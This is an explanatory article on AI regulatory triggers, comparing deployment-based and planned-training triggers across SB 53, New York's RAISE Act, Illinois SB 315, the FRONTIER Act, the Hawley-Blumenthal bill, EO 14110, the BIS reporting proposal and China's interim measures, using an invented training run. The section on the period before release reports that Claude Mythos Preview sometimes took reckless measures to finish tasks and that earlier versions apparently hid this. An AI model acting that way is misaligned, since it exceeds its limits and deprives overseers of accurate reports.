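# Completed or planned deployment as the trigger for AI regulation

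## What a regulatory trigger is and when it can apply

A regulatory trigger is the event or condition that brings a person, company or product under a legal duty. Many triggers are numerical. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the European Union's Digital Services Act as an example. Under the Act, an online platform must assess the systemic risks of its service only if it has at least 45 million average monthly users in the Union. The user count is an easy way to pick out the few platforms that deserve closer scrutiny, though it is a poor measure of how dangerous any one platform is.

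Laws on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) use thresholds in much the same way, but timing adds a difficulty. Developing an AI model takes months, and people inside the company can use it before anyone outside knows about it. The developer approves a plan, trains the model, tests it, often uses it internally, and only then offers it to customers. Legislators can attach a duty to any of these events or to the intention to carry one out. A completed trigger applies only after the training, use or release has taken place, while a planned trigger requires only an intention, a plan or a forecast. The choice affects how early a government can intervene and how much a developer must do because of an event that may never happen.

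### Coverage, duty, due date and breach

Disputes about triggers often confuse four things that a statute can place at different points in a model's life. Coverage is who or what the law applies to. The duty is what a covered developer must do, and the due date is the deadline for doing it. A breach is a failure that a regulator or court can act on.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), for example, covers a "frontier developer", a term that depends on a threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations in training. It puts further duties on a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, has the full text under the title *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

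One of the duties is to publish a transparency report on each new frontier model, with its intended uses, the languages it supports and any general restrictions on its use. A large frontier developer must add summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk. The report is due "before, or concurrently with," deployment, so a developer can be subject to the act for months before it has to publish one, and never has to if it abandons the model before deployment. This kind of duty is a condition on release, which a developer breaches only by releasing the model without meeting it. California's Attorney General can then sue a large frontier developer for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers must also publish the basic report, but the penalty clause does not cover them.

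Other duties in the same act do not depend on release. A large frontier developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Whether SB 53 applies before deployment therefore depends on the duty in question.

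The EU's AI Act separates coverage from the due date in another way. Article 52, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition for "systemic risk" or after "it becomes known that it will be met". On a plain reading, the notice could be overdue before the model has met the condition.

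A law can cover developers early without burdening them heavily. One law might cover a developer from the day it approves a plan but require only one short form. Another might apply only to finished models but forbid their release until an outside laboratory has tested them. The second law has the later trigger but would probably cost the developer far more.

### Training compute and why laws count it

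Most thresholds in AI law are amounts of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation on numbers in the form computers use for decimals. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts step by step as the model processes data. Training usually begins with a long stage on broad data, called pre-training, followed by shorter stages that refine the result. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare training compute to the distance a car has travelled, and a chip's performance, in operations per second, to the car's speed.

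The total number of operations is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each performs per second and the number of seconds they run. Heim and Koessler use the example of the Nvidia A100, an older AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second. One A100 running for a week performs 1.9 x 10^20 FLOP. At that rate, a developer would need to run about ten thousand chips for a year to reach 10^26 FLOP.

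Pistillo and colleagues give six reasons for building a legal threshold on this quantity:

- It correlates with what a model can do, and so, loosely, with the harm it could cause.
- Nobody can train a model without it, and a developer that cuts it to stay under a threshold will generally get a weaker model.
- It is a single, objective number.
- A developer can estimate it before training begins.
- Outsiders can check it afterwards, for instance through the records that cloud companies keep for billing.
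- It tracks money, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a 10^26 run at roughly $70 million in 2024, against $7 million for 10^25.

The fourth reason matters most for the choice between completed and planned triggers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) note that training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples. A developer chooses both figures when it designs the run, so it can calculate the total before training starts, and a law can refer to that total before the compute has been used.

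Compute is a crude measure of danger. Heim and Koessler explain that compute correlates imperfectly with a model's error on its training task, as does that error with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. Techniques that developers apply after pre-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, at a small fraction of the cost. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability, so a fixed threshold becomes outdated. Some specialised models, in biology for example, may be dangerous at amounts of compute far below any general threshold. Both papers conclude that a compute threshold should serve as a first filter that brings a model to a regulator's attention and leads to closer tests, but should not determine which safeguards the developer must adopt.

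Heim and Koessler also break the drafting task into five questions: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, which metric identifies those models, what value of the metric to use, and what to require above that value. A figure such as 10^26 FLOP is an answer to only the fourth. It doesn't specify when in the model's life the requirement should apply, which is a separate question from these five.

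There is also some disagreement about which compute to count. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised counting only pre-training, because later refinement usually took about 1% as much compute and leaving it out made little difference. The highest figure they knew of, apart from one small robotics model, was about 14%. Their argument holds only while the later stages use little compute compared with pre-training. The EU's AI Act and SB 53 both count the later stages. Pistillo and colleagues found no agreed standard for measuring compute. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), a summary of the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI, the Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure and excludes compute spent on failed experiments.

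### What a legal definition can contain

Compute is one of several possible elements in a legal definition of "frontier model", the usual name for the most advanced general-purpose models. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, sorts these elements into five kinds. The kinds differ in how early anyone can know whether a model fits the definition, and that limits which triggers a law can use.

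Technical inputs are facts about how a developer builds a model, such as the training compute, the number of parameters, and the size and type of the data. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a general threshold of 10^26 operations and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers know these inputs at least approximately in advance.

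A definition can instead rest on capabilities, or what the model can do. This is closer to what legislators care about, and it stays meaningful as algorithms improve. But developers generally cannot measure capabilities until they have trained the model, so a capability test can govern the period between training and release but is poorly suited to governing training itself. Drafters have tried to solve this problem by using forecasts of capabilities. The May 2024 version of California's SB 1047, which the governor later vetoed, included models trained with so much compute that they "could reasonably be expected" to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024.

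Risk is a third possible element. A definition based on risk could leave out a highly capable model that is demonstrably harmless, but risk is even harder to measure than capability and no easier to determine early.

Epistemic elements, as the institute calls them, separate models that regulators understand from models they do not. The precedent is American chemicals law, under which the Environmental Protection Agency lists substances that companies make or have made in the United States and treats any other substance as "new". A similar AI law would let a model drop out of the frontier category as regulators became familiar with it. Someone would still have to decide which models are unfamiliar, probably using a proxy such as compute.

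The last element is deployment context, meaning how many people use the model and who they are. The EU's AI Act includes the number of registered users among the factors the Commission weighs. A model used only by a government agency poses different risks from one open to the public. Still, the institute thinks deployment context seldom carries enough information to define a frontier model by itself. Some of this information is also unavailable until deployment, because a developer can name its intended customers while the model is still in training but cannot yet count its users.

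### The stages at which a trigger can apply

The earliest point at which a trigger can apply is the decision to train a model. At this stage the model is only a plan, so only a trigger based on planned activity can cover it. In 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule along these lines, which called for reports on "ongoing or planned activities".

The start of training is an observable event that can be dated. A law that pairs it with a compute threshold must also rely on a forecast of how much compute the developer will use, because the total on the first day is close to zero. SB 53's definition of a frontier developer combines the completed act of starting to train with this kind of forecast.

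A developer that keeps proper records can identify the day it crossed the threshold without relying on a forecast. That day may well fall in the middle of a training run, when nobody has made a decision and no one outside the company could notice anything.

Internal use comes next, when the developer's own staff or software use the model inside the company. The developer then often releases the model in two steps, first to selected partners and then to the public. Whether release to partners counts as deployment depends on the law's wording. SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, but excludes access whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Giving a partner the model to test would therefore not be deployment, but giving it to another partner to run a call centre would be. General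 release is the final stage. The corresponding EU term, "placing on the market", refers to the first time a provider makes the model available on the Union market, which can be later than its release elsewhere.

A single law may refer to several stages of a model's development. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's summary of the Commission's reading, the duties for a model that does qualify begin when its pre-training starts. California's SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology, when it reviews the act's definitions each year, to consider how far a person can tell before training or deploying a model whether the act will cover them.

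### An invented training run

The table below applies each law to the same hypothetical training run. A developer that has never trained a model above 10^25 FLOP plans 80 days of pre-training at 10^24 FLOP a day, the output of about 37,000 A100 chips at full speed. Late in the run, the developer decides to add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring process rewards the better attempts.

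| Date | Event | Training compute at the end of the day (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January | The developer approves the plan | 0 |
| 1 March | Pre-training starts | 10^24 |
| 10 March | The total passes 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 10 May | The developer decides to add reinforcement learning | 7.1 x 10^25 |
| 19 May | Pre-training ends | 8 x 10^25 |
| 1 June | Reinforcement learning starts, at the same daily rate | 8.1 x 10^25 |
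| 20 June | The total passes 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 20 July | Training ends | 1.3 x 10^26 |
| 25 July | Internal use starts | 1.3 x 10^26 |
| 1 September | Selected partners get access | 1.3 x 10^26 |
| 1 October | General release | 1.3 x 10^26 |

The January plan is for 8 x 10^25 FLOP, which is eight times the European threshold of 10^25 and a fifth below the American threshold of 10^26. A trigger based on planned compute could therefore apply at the European threshold from 10 January, 59 days before the total crosses it. At the American threshold, it could not apply until 10 May, when the developer, ten weeks into training, first plans to exceed that threshold. The total crosses it 41 days later. A law triggered by general release would first apply on 1 October, 68 days after the developer's own staff began using the model.

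Whether the model crosses a threshold also depends on how compute is counted. Reinforcement learning makes up about 38% of the final total. If a law counted only pre-training, as Heim and Koessler advised, this model would never reach 10^26. And if a law with the higher threshold accepted estimates within 30%, as the Commission does, the developer could report 9.1 x 10^25 for the finished model and stay below it.

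## The case for rules that apply once a system is deployed

A model's release is the easiest event for an outsider to date. The start of a training run, the day total compute passes 10^26 FLOP and the first internal use appear only in the records of the developer and its cloud provider, whereas a release usually comes with an announcement, a price list and customers. An official who suspects a breach can compare the release date with the date of the developer's report. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), as enacted, directs the state's Department of Technology to aim for definitions that people other than the developer can verify. Release only partly meets that standard, because anyone can see that a model is on sale but not how much compute went into it. A regulator still needs the developer's figures to know whether the act covers the model.

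Access is also how most harm would reach the public. Before release, only staff with access to the model and anyone who steals it could use it to get help with a pathogen or a fraud. After release, millions of people may be able to. A duty that applies at release therefore takes effect just as the number of people who could misuse the model jumps.

A release trigger also leaves research unregulated. A laboratory that trains a very large model, studies it and deletes it has no duties under such a rule. A law whose duties begin during development needs an exemption to get the same result. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models.

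Finally, a release trigger does not require proof of intent. A prosecutor has to show that the model was available without the required report. A trigger based on plans might also require showing what the company intended in March and who had approved it. Those plans can change, as they did for the hypothetical developer in the previous section, which planned to use 8 x 10^25 FLOP and ended with a model that used 1.3 x 10^26.

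### Newsom's objection to SB 1047

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, cited how AI systems are deployed when he vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down fully, and to write a safety and security protocol, "before beginning to initially train a covered model" (quoted in Digital Trends, *California governor vetoes AI safety bill*). In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk environment, used for critical decisions or given sensitive data, and that it imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system. He also warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones, so a law aimed only at large models could give the public a false sense of security.

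The first of these objections is hard to meet with a law that applies before training, because nobody knows at that point where customers will use a general-purpose model. At release, a regulator can at least require the developer to name the intended uses.

Still, the veto supports a release trigger less than it first appears to. Newsom objected to which models and uses the bill covered, not to how early its duties applied. In the same message he wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he called for "proactive guardrails". SB 53, which he signed exactly a year later, did not adopt his criterion either. It keeps a compute threshold, and a company that offers a frontier model only for writing birthday cards must publish the same kind of report as one that offers it for running a power grid. The timing did change, since SB 1047 would have required a safety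 protocol before training, while SB 53's main duty for each new model falls due at release.

### How a condition on release works

SB 53 requires a transparency report "before, or concurrently with," deployment. In it, a large frontier developer must summarise its risk assessments, state how far outside evaluators took part, and describe the other steps it took under its published safety framework. The assessments have to be run before they can be summarised, so a company that wants to release a model on 1 October must leave enough time beforehand to hire any outside testers, test the model, and write and approve the report. The act sets no separate deadlines for these steps, but they all have to be finished by the launch date the company chooses.

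The safety framework requirement strengthens this condition. The framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. A company that promises certain tests in its framework and then skips them is in breach even if it publishes its report on time. How far this strengthens the condition depends on how much the company chose to promise.

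The word "concurrently" weakens the formula. It lets a developer publish its report at the moment it opens the model to customers, so state officials and the public may have no time to read it first, even though the developer did the work in advance. A legislature that wanted advance notice would have to add a waiting period, say 30 days between report and release, which would hold back finished products. That would be a much heavier rule with the same triggering event.

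The existing condition is easy to meet, because a developer can put the required information in a system card, the long technical document that companies such as Anthropic publish with a new model. Most of what a smaller frontier developer must disclose is a product description with contact details. This light burden is an argument for the rule, though it also suggests that the act adds little to what the more open companies would have published anyway.

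### Four American definitions of "deploy"

The duty to publish a report depends on deployment, so the definition of deployment determines how early the duty applies. SB 53 counts giving any third party access to a model as deployment, unless the "primary purpose" of the access is to develop or evaluate the model. Without this exception, a developer would have to publish its report before giving the model to the outside testers whose work the report is supposed to describe.

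New York's RAISE Act now uses the same words, but its original definition was broader. The New York State Legislature's earlier text, *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, defined "deploy" as "to use a frontier model" or to make one foreseeably available to third parties, so a developer's own use could count. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). For the invented run, the amendment could move the date of deployment from 25 July, when staff begin using the model, to 1 September, when partners get access.

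Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It adds one word to the exclusion, which covers access for "researching, developing, or evaluating" the model. The research must be about the model itself, so the exclusion would probably cover a university group that studies how the model reasons, but it would not cover a biologist who uses the model to study proteins.

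Representative Jay Obernolte's bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, July 2026), copies the Californian definition but limits it to models made available in interstate or foreign commerce. The bill differs more in its penalties, as the table shows. The state dates and the Illinois penalties come from *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a comparison of the three state acts by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

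| Text | Primary purposes for which outside access is not deployment | Takes effect | Maximum penalty for a missing report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developing or evaluating the model | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developing or evaluating the model | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation, large developers only |
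| Illinois, SB 315 | Researching, developing or evaluating the model | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| FRONTIER Act | Developing or evaluating the model | Bill only | $1 million for each day, any frontier developer |

A developer that publishes its report ten days after the release could owe up to $10 million under the federal bill. In California, the same delay would probably count as one violation, which carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

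Illinois does not require large developers to have a safety framework until 1 January 2028, but the duty to publish a report has no separate start date and so appears to begin when the act takes effect, a year earlier. Reports in 2027 would therefore have to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. This gap should matter little in practice, because California already requires large developers to have a framework. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* argues that the three state laws amount to a national standard, since developers of advanced models will offer them in those states and across the country.

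All four texts also require a report when a developer deploys a substantially modified version of an existing model, but this kind of deployment is harder to observe. Customers may not notice an update as readily as a new model with a new name, and they can't easily tell how much the update changed. Under SB 53, each large developer explains in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. The FRONTIER Act defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how the developer deploys the model, such as a new feature or the release of the model's parameters, that makes a new risk assessment necessary. Commerce Department officials would write the detailed criteria. Read literally, the Act's definition might miss a model that the developer had retrained heavily but offered on the same terms as before.

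### Access for selected partners

The exclusion for evaluators is easy to apply to a testing laboratory or a call centre, but harder to apply to a limited release in which outsiders do real work with a model that its developer considers too dangerous to sell.

Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, is such a case. Anthropic wrote in the system card that it had withheld the model from general release because of its large increase in capabilities, and was instead using it in a defensive cybersecurity programme with a limited set of partners. The launch partners of this programme, Project Glasswing, include Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic also gave more than 40 other organisations access. On 7 April 2026, Gerstenhaber (2026), a vice president at Google Cloud, announced a private preview for select Google Cloud customers as part of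 the project.

Suppose Anthropic used more than 10^26 operations to train the model, so that SB 53 covers it. The partners are third parties that received the model for use, so the report was due by April unless the primary purpose of the access was to develop or evaluate Mythos Preview. That seems unlikely, because the partners were using the model for their own defensive security work, and any evaluation they did was mostly of their own software.

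On the other hand, Anthropic also promised to share what it learned with the rest of the industry, so it evidently expected the programme to produce knowledge as well as security fixes. SB 53 doesn't specify whose purpose counts when the developer wants to study a model and the partner wants to work with it. The wording of the exclusion suggests that it means the developer's purpose in giving access, which the developer knows best but can also describe in its own favour. But the exclusion applies only to the "primary" purpose, and it would be hard to present a programme in which more than 50 organisations put a model to work as mainly a test.

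Anthropic published a system card at the time of the limited release, so the dispute had little practical effect. It matters for the next developer, which may prefer to publish nothing. It also qualifies the claim that a release trigger removes the need to prove intention, because the exclusion depends on a purpose. A purpose is easier to prove than a plan, however, because once partners have access, a court can examine contracts, invoices, usage logs and what the partners did with the model.

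A rule tied to general release would have applied much later. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) dates the public launch of Fable 5, the first model of the same class for general use, to 9 June, nine weeks after Google Cloud's announcement. The American definitions count partner access as deployment, so the report is due about nine weeks earlier, in the period when a developer is most worried about its model.

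### Confidential deployment and the invented run

Early publication can itself be a problem, since a developer may want a few companies to repair their systems before it reveals what its model can do. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that deploys a model under confidentiality obligations for reasons of security or national security can postpone publishing its report until it first deploys the model without those obligations. It must still send the report to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security before the confidential deployment or at the same time.

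This leaves the trigger unchanged and changes only who reads the report. If its partners' contracts contained such obligations, Anthropic would have had to submit its report on Mythos Preview to a federal office in April but could have kept it from the public. The bill sets no limit on the delay. Because the postponement lasts until "such model" is deployed openly, a developer that retires a confidential preview and releases a successor might never have to publish the report on the preview. The successor would need its own report, but that report would not have to cover what happened during the preview.

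In the invented run, the developer gives selected partners access on 1 September and releases the model generally on 1 October. If the partners want the model for their own work, the transparency report is due by 1 September under all three state acts, assuming they are in force. That is 73 days after the total crossed 10^26 FLOP and 38 days after the developer's staff began using the model. If the partners are there mainly to test the model, the report is due by 1 October. The dates are the same under the federal bill, except that if the September deployment is confidential for security reasons, the developer could send the report to the government on 1 September and publish it a month later.

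### A bar on release in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Senate on 29 September 2025, would impose a much heavier condition than publishing a report. The bill would create an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over material such as the system's code, training data and parameters. Nobody could deploy a covered system without complying. The fine would be at least $1 million a day, the same figure that the FRONTIER Act sets as a maximum.

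The bill would bar deployment only if the developer did not take part in testing. The Department of Energy would test systems for risks such as loss of control or use as a weapon and give the developer a formal report, but the bill sets no pass mark, so a developer could release a system even after an alarming report. The bill would not create a licensing scheme, but it would require the Secretary of Energy to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing, within 360 days of enactment.

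The bill defines "deploy" as to "release, sell, or otherwise provide access to" a system outside the developer's custody, and it has no exclusion for evaluators. In the invented run, partner access on 1 September would be deployment even if the partners only tested the model. A developer outside the programme could not lawfully send its model to an independent laboratory, which is odd for a bill meant to encourage testing. The phrase "outside the custody of the developer" is also ambiguous. Most customers use a frontier model over the internet while its parameters stay on the developer's servers. If the phrase describes the system, a developer could argue that such a service is not deployment. The senators surely did not intend that, and a court would probably read the phrase as describing the people who get access.

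The bill also applies before release. Its definition of a covered developer includes a person who takes steps to begin a training run, and the daily fine applies to a failure to participate as well as to an unlawful deployment. A developer could therefore owe fines without having released anything. The bar on deployment adds pressure when the company has the most to lose from delay.

### China's test of service to the public

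The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in force since 15 August 2023, cover the use of generative AI to provide services to the public in mainland China, with no compute threshold. Article 2 expressly exempts companies, universities and other bodies that research, develop and use the technology but "have not provided" such services to the public, in the unofficial English translation. The trigger is therefore completed deployment to the public, and a company's internal use is exempt along with its research.

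Once a provider serves the public, some of its duties concern how it built the model. It must use data and underlying models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property in training, and take effective measures to improve the quality of its training data. Inspectors can require it to explain where the data came from and how workers labelled them. So a developer that hopes to launch a public service has good reason to follow these rules from the first day of training, even though the Measures would impose no duties on it if it never launched. The effect is similar to that of a condition on release, but stronger, because a provider cannot easily fix unlawful training data in the week before launch.

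Providers of services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must also carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. Article 17 imposes these duties but sets no deadline, and it refers to other state provisions for the procedure.

The main uncertainty is who counts as "the public", which the Measures do not define. An organisation can become a provider by offering a model through a programmable interface, which lets other companies build it into their own software. *Key Takeaways from China's Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures* (Open Legal Blog Archive, July 2023), a lawyers' note, predicted that the authorities would decide case by case, and warned that a broad reading could blur the exemption for companies and researchers. A programme like Project Glasswing might well fall outside the Chinese rules because its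 members are selected organisations, whereas SB 53 counts access by a single third party as deployment. The location of the customers also matters, as it does for the EU's "placing on the market". The invented run would come under the Measures on 1 October if the general release included mainland China.

### The period before release

The main objection to all these rules is that they require no report until someone outside the company has access to the model, however capable it is and whatever the developer does with it in the meantime. The forum post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* quotes Anthropic as saying that it used Mythos Preview quite broadly, often with less human interaction than earlier models had received. On rare occasions the model took reckless measures to finish a difficult task, and in a few cases earlier versions seemed to have hidden that they had done so. Outsiders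 could read about this because Anthropic published a system card when it gave partners access. If Anthropic had given no outsider access, none of the four American texts would have required a transparency report.

The drafters knew that release is not the only source of danger. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, and one of the disasters it lists is a model evading its developer's control, which could happen even if the model had no customers.

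Defenders of the release trigger can reasonably argue that it applies soon enough in most cases. Developers spend large sums on training and need customers to recover them, so most models expensive enough to matter will reach the market within months, and developers have to prepare to meet the condition by then. This argument is weaker for a company that gains more from keeping its best model for its own research, or that always uses a stronger model internally than the one it sells. Such a company could publish every report on time and still tell the public nothing about its most capable system.

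A better reply is that one law can have several triggers. New York and Illinois, like California, also require incident reports and regular summaries of internal-use risk, whether or not the developer ever releases the model. This reply is convincing, but it implies that deployment is not a sufficient trigger for the whole law. The claim that remains is that release is the right time for duties meant to inform the public about a product, such as disclosing its intended uses, restrictions and safety test results. How much a government needs to know before release depends on how much harm a model can do inside the company.

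A developer can avoid a duty that applies only at release by not releasing its model, and the more burdensome the duty, the stronger the temptation. The report that SB 53 requires takes too little work to deter a developer from releasing a valuable model. A long waiting period or a demanding test might deter release, and would then encourage internal use that the rule does not cover. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill largely avoids this problem because a developer that never releases its model would still have to join the evaluation programme.

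## The case for rules that apply to planned training or deployment

Before starting a very large training run, a company has to reserve thousands of chips, secure electricity, assemble data, choose the model's size and get senior approval for the spending. Recital 112 of the EU's AI Act, one of the numbered explanatory paragraphs that precede the law's articles, gives this planning as the reason for early notice. It says, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, that training "takes considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources", so a developer can know before training ends whether a model will pass a compute threshold.

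A developer that already knows its plans can easily tell a regulator about them, while a regulator that has to wait is at a considerable disadvantage. An agency that first hears of a model when training has finished must find qualified testers and work out what to ask them while the developer is preparing to sell. Some information is also much less useful by then. A company's defences against spies matter while the half-trained model is on its computers, and officials who learn about them after training cannot improve them during it. Changing course is also harder once the company has a finished model and has spent the money than before the run, when a new plan means some argument and delay.

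Unlike a rule triggered by release, a rule triggered by planned training can also cover models that their developers never intend to release. Such a rule need not delay training, because it can let a company start once it has given notice.

### Executive Order 14110

The United States tried this approach first. Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models. The term covered large general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. Companies had to report their ongoing and planned training and how they protected it, who owned and held the model's parameters, and how the model had performed in red-teaming, tests in which people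 try to make it misbehave. A company that had only planned a model could report little beyond the information about training.

The order's wording was inconsistent. Until the Secretary set technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A company planning its first model of that size had demonstrated an intent to develop one but had not yet trained it. Read strictly, the interim threshold therefore exempted that company from reporting its plans.

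The Commerce Department evidently read it differently. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Because BIS chose the recipients, no company had to decide for itself whether it had a plan.

The order also used the purchase of computing as an early trigger. It told the Secretary to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer that paid them to train a large AI model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The interim threshold covered a model that "requires" more than 10^26 operations, so the duty to report could have arisen before training finished. A purchase leaves a contract and an invoice, so it is much easier to date and prove than an intention. But the provision applied only to foreign customers,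 and a trigger based on purchases misses developers that train models in their own data centres.

### Quarterly notice under the BIS proposal

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out a permanent system in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*. An American company, organisation or individual would have to notify BIS every quarter if it "engages in, or plans, within six months, to engage in" either of two activities.

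One activity was a training run of more than 10^26 operations. The other was acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster with internal connections faster than 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that maximum would take about 320,000 of the A100 chips described earlier, which at full speed could perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days. For clusters, the executive order had mentioned only acquisition, development and possession, and BIS added plans to do any of these.

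The training trigger applied to "any AI model", so a company would not have to predict whether its model would be dangerous enough to count as dual-use. The trigger also did not depend on release, so a company that planned to train a model purely for its own research would have to report. The definition of a company could include universities. BIS left models trained mainly on biological data to a separate survey.

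BIS noted that the 10^26 threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use" at the time, and estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. A rule limited to completed training runs would therefore have required reports from few, if any, companies at first.

The filing dates were 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January, and each notice had to cover activities planned for the following six months. A run planned long in advance would therefore first appear in a notice three to six months before it started. A company that decided later would give less warning. If it decided on 16 April to start training in June, the run would first appear in the notice due on 15 July, after training had begun.

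A company would only have to email BIS to give notice. BIS would reply with questions on the topics in the executive order, and the company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer, and seven days to respond to requests for clarification. A company with nothing further to report would still have to confirm this for each of the next seven quarters, even if it had cancelled the run a week after announcing it.

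BIS estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year for all new respondents. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time, which is very little compared with the cost of the training. The estimate does not include the risk of a leak. Developers especially want to keep forthcoming training runs secret from their competitors. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive," asked for advice on how to store it, and promised to treat all submissions as confidential.

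### What BIS meant by "plans"

The proposal did not define "plans". It defined "knowledge" by reference to the export-control regulations, although that word does not appear in the paragraphs that set out the duty. BIS invited comments on every aspect of the proposal until 11 October 2024 and said it was particularly interested in the filing schedule, the handling of data and the thresholds, but it did not single out the meaning of "plans".

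A company can have several plans for the same model at once, such as a research proposal, a budget request, a reservation of chips and a signed decision. In the invented run from the first section, management decided on 10 May to add reinforcement learning that would take the total above 10^26 FLOP. Suppose an engineer had circulated the proposal on 1 April. If a proposal counted as a plan, the first notice was due on 15 April, 66 days before the total crossed the threshold. If only an approved decision counted, the notice was due on 15 July, 25 days after the crossing.

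The executive order's phrase "demonstrating an intent" at least suggested some outward sign, such as a contract for chips. BIS could have required notice once someone with authority to spend the money had approved the training run. That rule would have been easier to apply, though a company could have delayed approval until the day after a filing date.

The definition of a training run also did not explicitly require companies to add together the computation used in different stages. It covered "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", and gave pre-training and later fine-tuning as examples. The invented developer uses 8 x 10^25 FLOP in pre-training and 5 x 10^25 in reinforcement learning. If each stage counts as a separate process, neither exceeds 10^26 and the developer never has to notify BIS. BIS presumably mentioned the later stages because it wanted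 to count them. The AI Act avoids this problem by referring to the "cumulative" amount of computation.

### The Defense Production Act and the revocation

BIS based the proposal on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. BIS argued that makers of missile launchers, radar and cybersecurity software already used AI. It said the government therefore needed to know how many companies had, or planned to have, dual-use foundation models to decide whether to stimulate their development.

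This legal basis suits a planned trigger quite well, because officials who want to know what industry could supply in a future emergency have an obvious reason to ask about plans. It suits safety regulation less well. BIS had to present each safety question as a defence question, for example by arguing that an unreliable model could cause accidents in military equipment. The proposal would also have let BIS collect information but not license or delay training runs, however alarming a company's answers were.

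Companies may still have worried about how the government would use the information. Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* (2024), a law firm's note, described the reports as advance notice of activities that the government might want to subject to export restrictions. A company worried about such restrictions would have a motive to keep its plans vague until it was ready to train.

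The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. A later order, reproduced by CounselStack, directed officials to immediately review all actions taken under the revoked one. BIS had cited the revoked order as part of its authority, so the proposal was no longer backed by a presidential instruction. The revocation did not settle whether the Defense Production Act could authorize an ongoing duty to report plans, and no court ruled on the question because the rule never took effect.

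### Early notice under the AI Act

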